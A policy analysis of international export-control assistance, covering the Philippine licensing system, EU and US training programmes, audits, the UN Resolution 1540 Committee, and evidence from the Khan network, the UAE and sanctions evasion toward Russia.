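The law needed detailed rules before it could operate, and a committee from several ministries spent nearly two years writing them. The committee studied the systems of the EU, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took the military and dual-use parts of the national control list from the EU's lists. Those lists are the clearest European contribution at this stage, though the Philippines could have copied them without joining any programme. P2P's €3.5 million project for South-East Asia ran from September 2015 to August 2018, almost exactly the period between the signing of the law and the publication of its rules. The timing makes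 EU help with the rules likely, but the budget covered the whole region and does not show what the Philippines received.

A council of ministers approved the rules in August 2017, but collecting the signatures of 14 cabinet members took another year. These members had raised concerns about overlapping jurisdiction and the lack of a way for agencies to coordinate. The government published the rules in September 2018, after the kind of delay that foreign trainers could do little about.

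The office introduced the controls in phases to give companies time to adjust. Licensing began with exports in 2020 and was scheduled to extend to transit and transhipment in 2024, re-exports in 2025, brokering and other services in 2026, and imports in 2028. This was sensible for industry, but the schedule left transhipment outside the licensing system for four years after exports came in, even though the law was partly meant to stop smugglers from using the country as a hub.

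To export a listed item, a company first registers with the office and then applies for a licence. A licence for a single end user is valid for two years, and the office aims to decide within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A company that sells to several end users or countries can apply for a five-year licence if it has an internal compliance programme, and the office then has up to 90 days to decide. Officers check that the company has classified the item correctly and that the stated use makes sense. They also screen the buyer and the destination, and enter the results in a risk matrix. The office approves low-risk applications on normal conditions, attaches specific conditions to medium-risk ones, refers high-risk ones to committees drawn from several ministries, and refuses extreme-risk ones. An applicant can ask the office to reconsider, then appeal to the council of ministers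 and finally go to court.

The office can also control unlisted goods. When servomotors made in the Philippines turned up in drones in conflict areas, it began requiring licences to export the servomotors. This is better evidence that the system works than the law itself, because officials noticed a problem with a domestic product and acted on it. But it doesn't show whether the drone makers lost their supply.

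Donors have stayed involved in the Philippines, which is one of the 51 locations in P2P's current project. In 2026, Japan told the Australia Group about its outreach there. The office now provides some of the continuing training itself, through online courses it has built for companies and frontline officers.

### The American programme

EXBS covers more border work than P2P. According to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, an entry in the US Office of Management and Budget's inventory of federal programmes, EXBS trains border and law enforcement officers to detect, intercept, investigate and prosecute illegal transfers. It also aims to ensure that ports of entry have equipment to screen suspicious cargo, whereas P2P's project descriptions list training, legal advice and exchanges between officials. EXBS covers both conventional weapons and goods for weapons of mass destruction,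 while the EU has a separate P2P programme for conventional arms.

Otherwise the two programmes overlap. EXBS also helps governments set up independent licensing authorities and explains the rules to companies. Both donors worked in the Philippines, and both gave Jordan legal support when it drafted provisions on transit and transhipment. But the EU promises partners "mutual economic benefits", while the American entry gives US national security as the purpose of EXBS. A partner government may find the EU's account easier to justify at home, even if the American one seems more candid.

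EXBS's position has been uncertain since 2025. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio planned to cut US-based staff by 15 per cent. The State Department told Congress in its *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) that it intended to reorganise by 1 July and to restructure or eliminate offices that no longer advanced core policy goals. The department then dismissed more than 1,300 employees, according to PBS's *State Department is firing over 1300 employees under Trump administration plan*. The department also delayed its 2025 spending plan for foreign assistance while the government reviewed that aid.

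In the reorganisation, the department merged EXBS's parent, the nonproliferation bureau, with the arms control bureau in July 2025. In *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary responsible for the new bureau, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the merger was long overdue and that the two old bureaus had often been at odds.

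His account of the new bureau's first six months includes help for partner countries, but his example is the screening of foreign investment, and he does not mention EXBS there. He expected to spend almost $9 billion of foreign assistance from the 2025 budget, but that total covers ten programmes, including work against drug trafficking and terrorism, so it gives little indication of spending on export controls.

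The budget office still lists EXBS, under the old bureau's name, so there is no good reason to conclude that the programme has closed. But a partner country that planned its training around American support would have reason to look for a second donor. Outside assessments are also hard to find through the official entry. The budget office says it is still working with federal auditors to add links to their reports.

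### What the auditors found

The EU's spending has had closer public scrutiny, though mostly through audits of a larger programme. That programme, the Centres of Excellence for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, was launched in 2010. The Centres are networks of officials and experts, in which eight regional secretariats connect national teams drawn from different ministries. Their projects range from laboratory safety to training for emergency services. The budget was €109 million for 2009 to 2013 and €130 million for 2014 to 2020. The Commission managed P2P's dual-use projects within this programme, and the four in the table cost about €12 million in total.

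The European Court of Auditors (2014) concluded that the centres could help reduce risks from outside the EU. It also found parts of the structure unfinished and made six recommendations. By the court's second audit in 2018, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service had fully carried out three of them. Partner countries had more say in projects, the regional secretariats had technical experts, and a committee that coordinated the agencies was meeting again. Two other recommendations, on faster projects and a larger role for EU embassies, were only partly complete.

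The auditors judged that the Commission had not acted on the sixth recommendation, which was to concentrate money where the risks to the EU were greatest. The number of partner countries had grown from 43 to 58. The Commission considered project proposals first come, first served, and did not use risk as a criterion. Only five of 66 projects, with 9 per cent of the spending, dealt exclusively with chemical risks, although the EU's intelligence centre considered a chemical threat the most likely.

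The Commission disputed this finding. It replied that Ebola and avian flu had reached or threatened Europe from far beyond its neighbourhood, and that the war in Syria had made regional projects in the Middle East difficult. It also said it could not impose priorities on a voluntary programme without losing its partners' trust. The point about disease is a fair defence of spending on laboratories in West Africa. The Commission's defence of first-come, first-served, that it favoured the proposals that were most ready, is weaker because a well-prepared proposal can still address a minor risk.

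The expansion also slowed the help. Countries waited an average of 19 months for a workshop to assess their needs or write an action plan, while the Commission's research centre had cut staff time for this work by almost half. By October 2017, 26 of the 58 countries had finished a needs assessment and 18 had an action plan.

The auditors' most serious criticism was that the programme had no clear objectives or outcome indicators, which "made it impossible to assess the results" in terms of better capacity to deal with these risks. Outside experts had produced monitoring reports on six of 60 projects. All the project evaluations relied on documents, and evaluators could not complete a third of them because documents were missing. Final evaluations came an average of 19 months after a project's final report, so any lessons arrived late. Few training activities continued after their projects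 ended.

Even so, the auditors concluded that the centres had helped reduce the threats, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that nobody could assess the results. The conclusion seems to rest on things they could observe, such as new national teams, regional contacts and completed courses. These may well have made people safer, but the audit doesn't show that they did.

The Commission admitted the weakness and accepted all the recommendations in the 2018 report. It said it was already developing indicators based on its earlier work on export controls, which suggests that P2P may have been ahead of the centres on measurement. The auditors did not grade the four P2P projects separately, so it is unclear how far their criticism applies to P2P.

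### What counting workshops and laws leaves out

P2P's published achievements still consist mostly of activities, laws and lists. The EU Global Threats programme reports that Moldova has updated its legislation and that Morocco has completed its legal framework and is applying it. For the Gulf and Middle East project, it reports new control lists in "some partner countries" without naming them. It also says that all members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations are developing control frameworks, which groups Singapore, where a strategic goods law has existed since 2002, with countries that are just starting.

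A count of adopted lists does not show whether anyone keeps them current. In 2013, Serbia had adopted "some version" of the EU list, but it was four years out of date. A count of laws would have included the Philippines from 2015, five years before its office began licensing exports. Attendance figures can also mislead, because a customs officer who completes a course may move to another post the following month.

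Figures from a working licensing office can also mislead. The recorded value of strategic exports from the Philippines rose from $3.6 million in 2020 to $13.9 billion in 2022. The country was already a major exporter of electronics, so most of the increase probably came from companies entering the licensing system. Refusals are just as hard to interpret, because an office that refuses no applications may have honest exporters or officers who approve anything.

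It is also hard to tell which donor, if any, deserves the credit. The Philippines had help from three donors at once. Serbia was aligning its laws with the EU's because it wanted to join, so it might have passed similar laws without a training programme.

Donors could measure some of this more directly by recording how long a partner country takes to adopt each annual change to the EU list, and how many trained officials are still in their posts two years later. The Commission has suggested using exercises as indicators. For example, trainers could give licensing officers an application with a fictitious end user, before the training and again a year later, and count how many officers detect the deception. That would show whether the officers had learned to recognise a suspicious order, but not whether their ministry would support them if they refused one from an important exporter.

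## How Resolution 1540 matches requests for help with donors

A government that wants help with its export controls can approach the EU or the United States directly. It can also ask a United Nations committee, which the Security Council created under Resolution 1540 in 2004, to find a donor. The resolution also creates much of the need for help, because it obliges every state to have export controls, even states that no supplier regime has ever briefed.

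### What every state has to do

The Security Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004, a few months after the exposure of the A. Q. Khan network. The 1540 Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* sets out the duties. No state may support a non-state actor that tries to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. Every state must pass and enforce laws that forbid these activities, including attempts and financing. It must also control "related materials", meaning goods and technology that could contribute to such weapons. This requires it to:

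- account for the materials and secure them in production, use, storage and transport;
- protect them physically;
- police its borders against trafficking and illicit brokering;
- control exports, transit, transhipment and re-exports, including the finance and transport behind them, with checks on end users and penalties for violations.

A non-state actor is any person or organisation acting without the lawful authority of a state, including ordinary smugglers as well as terrorists. In the earlier example of the glass-lined reactor, customs officers in a port state might have had no legal grounds to hold the crate. Since 2004, that state has been legally required to give them such grounds.

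The resolution is less clear about how strict the law must be. It calls for "appropriate effective" measures, so a government with little industry and one small port can argue that modest controls are appropriate.

### From voluntary lists to a universal duty

A licensing officer can't apply an export law without knowing which goods it covers. The 1540 Committee neither requires nor endorses any control list, but it notes that several conventions and multilateral arrangements have published their own. The resolution defines related materials as items covered by treaties and multilateral arrangements, or included on national control lists. It calls on states to develop such lists where they need them.

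The supplier regimes are the main arrangements of this kind. Before 2004, a state outside them had no general duty to control these goods and could choose whether to copy the regimes' lists. That year the Council required every state to control them, though each can still choose its own list. This helps explain why so many states have since copied the Australia Group's lists. The suppliers still write the lists that most states use to meet the duty.

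### Whether the Council was entitled to legislate

States normally take on duties like these by joining a treaty, but Resolution 1540 binds them whether or not they have joined one. A government that had stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention still had to control the materials for chemical weapons. The Council could impose this because it declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security and acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with such threats. The Charter obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions.

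India and Pakistan were among the states that objected in 2004. Critics argued that Chapter VII was meant for particular crises, and that the Council was using it to write general laws with no end date. The Council has only 15 members, and the five permanent ones, each with a veto, all have nuclear weapons. In a treaty negotiation, other states could have demanded disarmament or access to technology in return for accepting new controls.

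Supporters replied that the existing treaties mostly governed what states did, while the Khan network had shown how much private traders could do. A new treaty would have taken years, and smugglers could have used the ports of any state that refused to sign. The Council had set a precedent in 2001 by imposing general duties to stop the financing of terrorism. Resolution 1540 lets each state choose its own legal means, and the Committee does not impose sanctions or investigate violations.

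The reply is stronger on legality than on fairness. States accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN, and Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council in 2004, voted for the resolution despite its objections. The Council's elected members change every year, and the Council has voted several times to continue the Committee's work, most recently in 2022, when the vote was unanimous. But the need to act quickly in 2004 does not justify denying most states a vote on a duty that has lasted more than twenty years.

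### How a request reaches a donor

The Committee consists of the Council's 15 current members, supported by up to nine experts. The experts keep a table for each state, called a matrix, that records what the state has done about each duty. An "X" means that the state has taken a relevant step or cited a law, though it may not fully comply. A question mark means that the law it cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A government can therefore use the matrix to help decide what assistance to request.

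The International Peace Institute's *Guide to UN Counterterrorism* (2012) describes the Committee as a clearinghouse that puts states needing help in touch with those offering it. A government seeking help writes to the Committee's chair, usually with a completed template. The Committee publishes the request or a summary and sends it to registered providers. An interested provider can then make an offer, and has to agree on a project with the government and find the money for it. UNICRI (2024), the UN's crime and justice research institute, sorts requests and offers by the paragraph of the resolution they concern. A request about transhipment, for example, appears opposite the offers on that subject.

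In a diplomatic note of 5 December 2024, Madagascar (2024) asked for help with its legal framework, its national control list and practical skills for detecting and responding to threats involving sensitive goods. It also asked for specialist equipment for customs officers at its points of entry. Madagascar's *Demande d’assistance adressée au Comité 1540* (2024), the form on the legal framework, asks for an assessment of existing rules and names the minister of the armed forces as the first contact. The requests and their order are sensible, because customs officers with new equipment would still need a law and a control list.

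*What's New?* (2025), the 1540 Committee's log of website updates, records that the Committee published Madagascar's request on 13 January 2025. It has no other entries about Madagascar that year, whether for an offer of help or a project. A donor may have replied privately, but another government deciding whether to fill in the forms would find no public evidence that doing so had helped Madagascar.

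Madagascar's request also fell in a long gap between the 1540 Committee's formal meetings. The Committee's meeting summaries (2025) show that it met on 2 December 2024, three days before the date of Madagascar's note, and not again until 17 June 2025. The experts next briefed members on the status of requests on 15 July. They may have circulated Madagascar's request in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the gap delayed a reply.

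### Who pays and who does the work

The Committee arranges help but does not fund or deliver export-control projects, so it can't supply Madagascar with a scanner or pay for a year of training. Its experts can advise a government on drafting its national report, request for assistance or action plan, as far as the Committee's resources allow.

In 2008 the experts proposed a voluntary funding mechanism for assistance. The 1540 Committee (2009) reported to the Council that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) had recommended using an existing fund, the UN Trust Fund for Global and Regional Disarmament Activities. UNODA administers the fund, and states contribute voluntarily. States can use it to pay for projects that answer requests to the Committee. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on U.S. contribution to the United Nations* (2011), the United States promised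 the fund $3 million.

Costa Rica's action plan shows how these bodies divide the work. An action plan is a voluntary document setting out how a government will carry out the resolution. The counter-terrorism committee of the Organization of American States led a first workshop in August 2025. UNODA organised a second in April 2026 with that committee and the 1540 Committee, and Germany paid for it. According to UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026), more than 40 people from nearly 20 Costa Rican ministries and institutions attended. Costa Rica was still developing the plan after the second workshop, and the plan is itself only a step towards new laws and controls.

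Providers include states, the IAEA, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and private foundations. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism has been a registered provider since 2019, according to its *Open briefing for Member States and international, regional and subregional organizations* (2025). Some help comes from states that were recently outside the supplier regimes. In February 2026, for example, India and UNODA trained more than 20 officials from nine countries in Asia and Africa, including Kazakhstan, Namibia and Viet Nam.

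Much of the practical work on export controls goes through the EU's P2P programme and the American EXBS programme. In a letter in UNICRI's *Third issue of 1540 Compass* (2024), a journal about the resolution, a P2P team leader and the American office that runs EXBS reported that P2P had helped 53 countries. The two programmes had just held the seventh workshop in a series on drafting one Vietnamese law. Only 24 states had requests on the Committee's matching list in June 2025, so many countries evidently get help without using the list. That is reasonable for countries that donors already know, but the Committee is more useful to countries they have overlooked, as long as a donor responds to the request.

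UNODA also has to look for money. It has asked potential donors to support both projects for small island states and an AI tool that would help officials identify controlled goods. Its newsletter describes the funding environment as "increasingly constrained and competitive".

### What the figures show

Most of the latest figures come from the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), which Ambassador Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama delivered on 6 August. The number of offers comes from the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), which he delivered on 19 November.

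| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| States that have submitted a first national report | 185 of 193 | August 2025 |
| Voluntary action plans | 48, from 39 states | August 2025 |
| States with a national contact point | 156 | August 2025 |
| Requests for matching with a donor | 33, from 24 states | June 2025 |
| States asking the Committee itself for help with a report or action plan | 11 | August 2025 |
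| Registered offers of help | 46 states and 20 organisations | November 2025 |

By March 2026 the number of contact points had risen to 157, while the number of first reports had not changed.

The number of reports is high, but a state can report before it has all its laws in place, and some reports are old. Liberia, for example, last submitted one in 2013. The 39 states with action plans, about a fifth of UN members, have at least set out what they intend to do.

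The Committee's 2025 briefings and meeting summaries do not give the number of requests it has matched with a donor, or the number a donor has fulfilled. Its experts produced three reports on the status of requests in 2024, and members discussed requests at several meetings, but the published summaries mention "progress" on matching without giving a figure. Without these numbers, outsiders can't calculate a success rate or tell how long a request usually waits.

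The number of new requests for help is uncertain. Alfaro said in August 2025 that no requests for matching had arrived that year. His October count, in the 1540 Committee's *Open Briefing for Member States and International, Regional and Subregional Organizations* (2025), was five requests since October 2024. In November he told the Council that five had arrived in 2025. He may have repeated the October figure with the wrong starting date, or the August count may have left out requests for direct help.

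Some requests were still unresolved in October 2025, when the 1540 Committee mentioned feedback from states on their pending requests. It did not say how many requests were pending or how long the states had waited.

On paper there are enough providers, since 66 states and organisations offer help and only 24 states had asked to be matched. But some of the offers may be out of date. In 2024 the Committee invited every state and 39 organisations to update theirs, and by August 2025 only two states and one organisation had done so. An offer also doesn't commit the provider to accept a particular request. A provider that offers legal advice can't help with Madagascar's customs equipment, and one that funds equipment may prefer to help a country with a busier port.

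In November 2024 the Committee revised its procedures to circulate requests and process replies faster. It published a new request template in January 2025, a few days after Madagascar's request. Faster circulation mainly helps if requests are being delayed in New York, rather than being read by donors who decide not to respond. The published figures do not show which happens more often.

### What Resolution 2663 changed

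On 30 November 2022, the Council adopted Resolution 2663, which extended the Committee's mandate by ten years, to November 2032. A long mandate suits work like the Philippine trade law, which took ten years to pass and another five to put into operation. The Council also told the Committee to review its matching procedures periodically, keep an up-to-date list of providers and hold open briefings where states can present offers. The Committee must carry out two comprehensive reviews of how states are implementing Resolution 1540, the first by December 2027.

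The resolution left funding voluntary. The 1540 Committee writes on its *Funding and Financing of Assistance* page that the Security Council "continues to encourage" contributions, including for projects that answer requests. A government that asks for help therefore depends on a donor choosing to provide it.

Resolution 2663 also encouraged the Committee to write voluntary technical guides. The Committee adopted the first, on export controls, in September 2025, almost three years later. It covers legislation, licensing and control lists, following the relevant parts of the matrix. A ministry can use it to see what the Committee's experts will look for, without waiting for a donor. States could also see the guide as more legitimate than earlier guidance, most of which supplier regimes wrote, because it comes from a UN body. But only the 15 Council members approved it, so most states had no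 vote on it, just as they have none on the regimes' lists.

### Disputes inside the Council

The Committee's experts can do little without its members' agreement. Under its no-objection procedure, any member can block a proposal from the experts, even one to attend a workshop. *Non-Proliferation* (2026), by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, describes the underlying disagreement. The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia insists that they act under the Committee's strict direction.

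The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee* records how this came up in the August 2025 debate. The American delegate accused Russia of keeping experts away from events, especially those with Western sponsors. Russia's delegate replied that the resolution imposes serious obligations on national authorities, which nobody should use as a pretext for interfering in a state's internal affairs. This is a milder form of the objection from 2004. Russia accepts the duty but does not want the Committee to become an inspector. That concern is understandable, but an expert explaining the resolution at a voluntary workshop hardly seems to threaten anyone's sovereignty.

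The delegates also disagreed about the supplier regimes. China called for an end to restrictions on peaceful uses in developing countries, and Pakistan warned the regimes against "cartelization". The United States accused China of blocking the Committee's 2025 programme of work by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade, which China denied. Members rejected six revisions of the programme and never adopted one, so the dispute over access to technology held up a committee whose job includes helping states with export controls.

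The Council was also slow to choose a chair. In early 2025 its monthly presidents stood in until Alfaro's appointment on 29 May. In 2026 members had still not allocated the chairs of the Council's committees by the annual briefing on 16 March, so the United States, which held the presidency that month, spoke for the 1540 Committee. Only six of the nine expert posts were filled. At that meeting the British diplomat MacNaughtan said in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* that "unwarranted objections" were still keeping experts from outreach events. In late April Bahrain's ambassador was standing in as chair, and an expert read out his closing remarks in Costa Rica.

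The Committee did agree on a programme for 2026, after only one draft. Laura Navalta, the British official who worked on it, told UNODA that her team balanced members' priorities and avoided subjects likely to divide them. The programme gives priority to technical assistance, but members will now discuss the reports on requests for help only every six months.

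## Whether the programmes reduced diversion

Donors can count workshops, laws and licensing offices, but a fall in diversion is harder to observe. It also depends on a series of steps that can fail at several points.

Four steps have to work for control assistance to keep the glass-lined reactor from the earlier example out of a weapons programme. The partner country has to pass a law, and the law has to lead to an office that examines applications. Licensing and customs officers then have to pick out the suspicious order among thousands of ordinary ones. Finally, the trading company they stop must not ship the reactor through another country instead. If each step worked 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 24 per cent of the time.

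| Step | What would show that it works | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance leads to a law | States that get help legislate sooner than similar states that don't | Moderate: several partners passed laws with donors' help, but often under outside pressure too |
| The law leads to licensing | Officials decide real applications and refuse bad ones | Moderate for a few countries, thin for most |
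| Officials detect bad shipments | Realistic tests, or seizures compared with all illicit traffic | Weak: nobody knows how much illicit traffic there is |
| Traffickers do not just move | Diversion falls across a whole region | Weak: the best data concern sanctions, not assistance |

### Laws and licensing offices

*Complying by Denying* (Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth, 2011) is a quantitative study of why states adopt export controls. Possible explanations include a government's administrative capacity, international norms, rewards or penalties from other states, and a change of leader. Donors' training mainly affects capacity. If rewards or a new leader matter more, a country might have passed its law at about the same time without any workshops. Because studies of this kind measure whether states adopt controls, even a strong result would not show whether fewer goods reached the wrong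 users.

*The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to measure what happens after a law passes. The index, from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research organisation, scores 200 countries and territories out of 1,300 points, using 104 indicators that mostly concern nuclear trade. By its count, only 76 have a comprehensive export-control law, meaning one that covers both items made for nuclear use and dual-use items. Morocco, a partner in the EU's P2P programme, is the only country to have joined this group since the 2021 edition. Many other partners already had laws, but one new country in two years is slow progress almost two decades after Resolution 1540 required every state to have controls.

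Even so, the average score rose from 546 points in 2021 to 579, and Albright and colleagues found a similar improvement on the 99 unchanged indicators alone. On average, countries earn 63 per cent of the available points for legislation, 54 per cent for the ability to monitor and detect trade, and 42 per cent for enforcement. We would expect this pattern if governments find it easier to pass a law than to apply it.

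The index's enforcement score is a poor measure of whether officers stop diverted goods. A country earns points for belonging to Interpol and for having a border guard and an extradition agreement with the United States or the United Kingdom. Bahrain has the best enforcement score among the 86 countries that the index classes as neither major suppliers nor transhipment risks, yet its export-control law falls in the lowest category. In the same group, Myanmar's law is in the second-best category, but Albright and colleagues list the country among those involved in military-related violations of UN sanctions on North Korea.

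The index also counts participation in training and outreach towards the enforcement score. If a researcher compared the scores of countries that had and had not received assistance, part of any difference would come from attendance at the training, even if nobody had learned anything. The index is still useful for finding gaps in a particular country's system, which is one of its intended purposes, but it can't establish whether assistance works.

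Individual cases are better evidence than the scores of whether countries have moved from passing laws to licensing exports. For example, the Philippine office's decision to control the servomotors found in drones is direct evidence that the office works. Few partner countries have published accounts as detailed.

### Which countries donors choose

Even perfect measurements would not allow a simple comparison of partner countries with the rest, because donors do not choose their partners at random.

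Comparing diversion in partner and non-partner states could mislead in either direction, because donors don't choose partners at random. They need governments that will cooperate, and those governments were probably going to improve their controls anyway. If most partners were like Serbia, which was copying EU law in order to join the EU, the comparison would make assistance look better than it is. But donors also look for risky places, such as busy transhipment ports. A port like Dubai's would have more diversion than a quiet one even after years of excellent training, so assistance would look useless or even harmful if most partners were like Dubai.

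The EU applies both criteria, so the bias could run in either direction, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. Comparing a country before and after the training avoids only some of this problem, because donors may arrive just after a scandal, when the government was about to act anyway.

States that ask the 1540 Committee for help may be a better comparison group, because they have all shown some willingness to improve their controls. If a donor answers one request and leaves a similar one waiting, a researcher could compare how the two countries' controls develop over the next few years. Donors may still favour the country with the larger port, so the comparison would have to account for trade volumes. It would also require the Committee to publish which requests donors have met, and when.

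Donors have long known about the lack of data. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, called in 2007 for better data on proliferation risks and on the results of American efforts against nuclear trafficking networks. The European auditors made much the same complaint about the EU's larger programme in 2018.

### Counting the cases that authorities detect

Researchers can count only the cases of diversion that somebody discovered. Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko observed in *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (2007) that goods supplied for peaceful purposes had played a prominent part in the known cases of nuclear proliferation, and they called all of these cases failures of export control. That is fair, but a list of known cases is bound to consist of failures, because when a refused licence or a cautious customs officer discourages a buyer, the episode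 rarely leaves a public record.

Starks (2024), in *Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways*, used published US government documents on export violations to assemble a larger sample of more than 800 cases between 2007 and 2022. For each case, he recorded the kind of technology, the final destination and any countries the goods passed through. Earlier datasets often left out these intermediate countries, which assistance programmes are most meant to reach.

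Starks then treated the countries as a network linked by illicit shipments. He used a statistical model to estimate what makes a link more or less likely, allowing for the way one link can depend on others. A country's economic globalisation and its proximity to others both affected how likely it was to be involved in illicit dual-use transfers. This supports the idea that risk depends partly on geography and trade, which training courses cannot change.

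More surprisingly, he found mixed evidence that states belonging to more supplier regimes were more likely to receive illicit dual-use goods. Members tend to have advanced industries that buy many sensitive goods, so a trafficker can hide an illicit order more easily among legitimate ones. Their governments may also cooperate more closely with American investigators, which would bring more of their cases into the sample. The result therefore doesn't show that membership encourages smuggling.

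Judging assistance by the number of detected cases would run into the same problem. Suppose that traffickers send 100 illegal shipments a year through a port and customs officers catch 5. After the officers are trained, traffickers send only 60 a year and the officers catch 15. Recorded cases have tripled, although undetected shipments have fallen from 95 to 45. Someone who saw only the records could conclude that the training had made things worse, or that a port with no inspections had no illegal shipments.

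Starks acknowledges that he cannot obtain a complete set of violations, and all of his initial cases come from one government. The data are useful for learning which routes traffickers have used. To test whether traffickers abandoned a route or moved to another after a country improved its controls, researchers would need to combine the data with the dates of new laws and training projects.

### Malaysia and the Khan network

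The step from assistance to law is easier to see in Malaysia, because it passed an export-control law six years after the need for one became public.

A. Q. Khan, who had helped build Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, sold the technology abroad through a private network of engineers and traders. Libya, one of his customers, wanted thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the type of uranium needed for a bomb. No single supplier could provide everything without attracting attention, so the network ordered parts from workshops in different countries. A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made centrifuge components at a plant near Kuala Lumpur and shipped them to Dubai. The company said it did not know what they were for.

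British and American intelligence had been following the network, and in October 2003 the authorities diverted to Italy a ship carrying some of the parts. Neither Malaysian licensing officers nor Emirati customs had found the shipment. Detection can depend on intelligence work, as it did here, and donors' workshops do not usually cover that.

The Malaysian connection became public in early 2004. The United States urged Malaysia to tighten its controls, while Malaysian politicians protested that President Bush had singled out their country. That February, Malaysian police published the results of an investigation. Later that year, Malaysia agreed to let American customs officers work at its ports under the Container Security Initiative, which screens cargo bound for the United States. But Malaysia did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

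Lack of skill may explain some of Malaysia's delay, but lack of information can't, since the country had just been at the centre of the world's best-known trafficking case. The government also had little to gain in security from controlling exports to distant countries, and it worried that licensing would slow trade and discourage investors. Governments in many other middle-income countries probably reason similarly.

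Najib Razak became Malaysia's prime minister in 2009 and sought closer relations with the United States. President Obama was making nuclear security a priority and preparing a summit in Washington for April 2010. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act that spring, and Obama congratulated Najib on his stance during the summit. The timing suggests that the change of leader and the prospect of better political and economic relations led Malaysia to pass the law. Foreign experts may still have improved its text and made it easier to implement.

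The act appears to have led to a functioning system. Malaysia ranks 40th in the 2023/24 index with 882 points, far above the world average, and in 2025 it added a rule on AI chips in response to concern about smuggling. It is less clear how much diversion the law prevented. A workshop making centrifuge parts would now have to check them against a control list, and officials would have grounds to stop the export. But if the order described the parts as ordinary oil-industry equipment, someone would still have to notice that the description was false.

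### The United Arab Emirates

The Khan network needed Dubai as well as Malaysia. A trading company in Dubai could receive parts from several countries and send them on under new paperwork through a port that handled enormous volumes of legitimate cargo. After this and other transhipment scandals, the Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007.

The United Arab Emirates passed an export-control law in 2007, while the United States was applying pressure. *A Strategic Challenge* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023) explains that a supplier government can draft a rule that would label a country a "destination of diversion concern". The label would bring closer scrutiny of a wide range of exports to that country, including ordinary ones, so its government has an incentive to act before the rule takes effect. The US Commerce Department proposed a category of this kind in February 2007, and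 the Emirates passed the law later that year. For an economy that depends on re-exports, the threat of delays to ordinary trade was probably more persuasive than an offer of training.

On paper, the Emirati system is now one of the better ones. The country has declared adherence to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines, is covered by P2P's Gulf project, and ranks 36th in the 2023/24 index, ahead of several EU members. Yet the US Bureau of Industry and Security has named it as a common transhipment point for restricted goods bound for Russia or Belarus. Fifteen years after the law, traders could still move at least some restricted goods through the country to some destinations, much as they had before.

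The Emirates could have become much better at stopping nuclear goods for Iran while electronics reached Russia, either because officials missed them or because the government did not regard the trade as wrong. The index score doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would require figures for inspections, refusals and prosecutions, separated by type of goods and destination.

### Western goods for Russia after 2022

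Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led to a much larger test. The EU, the United States and their allies banned exports of many goods to Russia, and traders looked for indirect routes through the Caucasus, Central Asia, Türkiye and the Emirates. Several states along these routes had received years of export-control assistance, and Türkiye and Kazakhstan participate in the NSG.

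Simple trade totals may overstate the rerouting. According to *Under the Radar* (2023), from SOC ACE, a research programme on organised crime and corruption, Georgia and Kazakhstan both reported a 20 per cent rise in imports from the EU in 2022. Global Trade Review's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* reports that exports from Europe and the United States to Russia's customs-union partners rose by around $1 billion after the sanctions. Some of that increase could be legitimate, for example if Kazakh shops that used to buy European goods from distributors in Moscow started to order them directly.

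Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2023), in *The Eurasian roundabout*, separate these explanations by comparing products. Exports of sanctioned goods should rise faster than those of other goods if traders were evading the sanctions, but there would be no particular reason to expect this if Kazakh buyers were only changing distributors. The study uses monthly figures reported by the exporting countries and covers 5,369 product lines from January 2017 to December 2022.

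Trade estimates are consistent with sanctions evasion. *The Eurasian roundabout* reports that sales of sanctioned goods from the EU to Russia fell about 80 per cent more steeply than sales of other goods, while exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by 30 per cent relative to other goods. The pattern also appeared in products similar to the sanctioned ones, possibly because some exporters declared banned items under neighbouring tariff codes.

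The extra trade through these three countries replaced only a small fraction of what Russia had lost in direct imports. In *EBRD analyses trade flows between Russia, Caucasus and Central Asia*, Usov also describes the scale of possible evasion as limited. (The EBRD is the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where the study's authors work.) This is the best available evidence that traffickers do not move all their business when one route closes. However, EU controls closed the direct route, so the result supports strong controls at the source but is little evidence of whether training Kazakh customs officers helps.

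The study is also limited to three intermediate countries. IntelliNews' *Exports from the West to Central Asia boom* reports that the Institute of International Finance, a banking association, found that Türkiye, China and India increased their exports both directly to Russia and to Central Asia, so goods can change hands more than once before they reach Russia. Trade value is a crude measure of harm, because a few boxes of microchips could matter more to a missile factory than a trainload of machinery. *The Eurasian roundabout* notes that the increase can be large for specific product groups.

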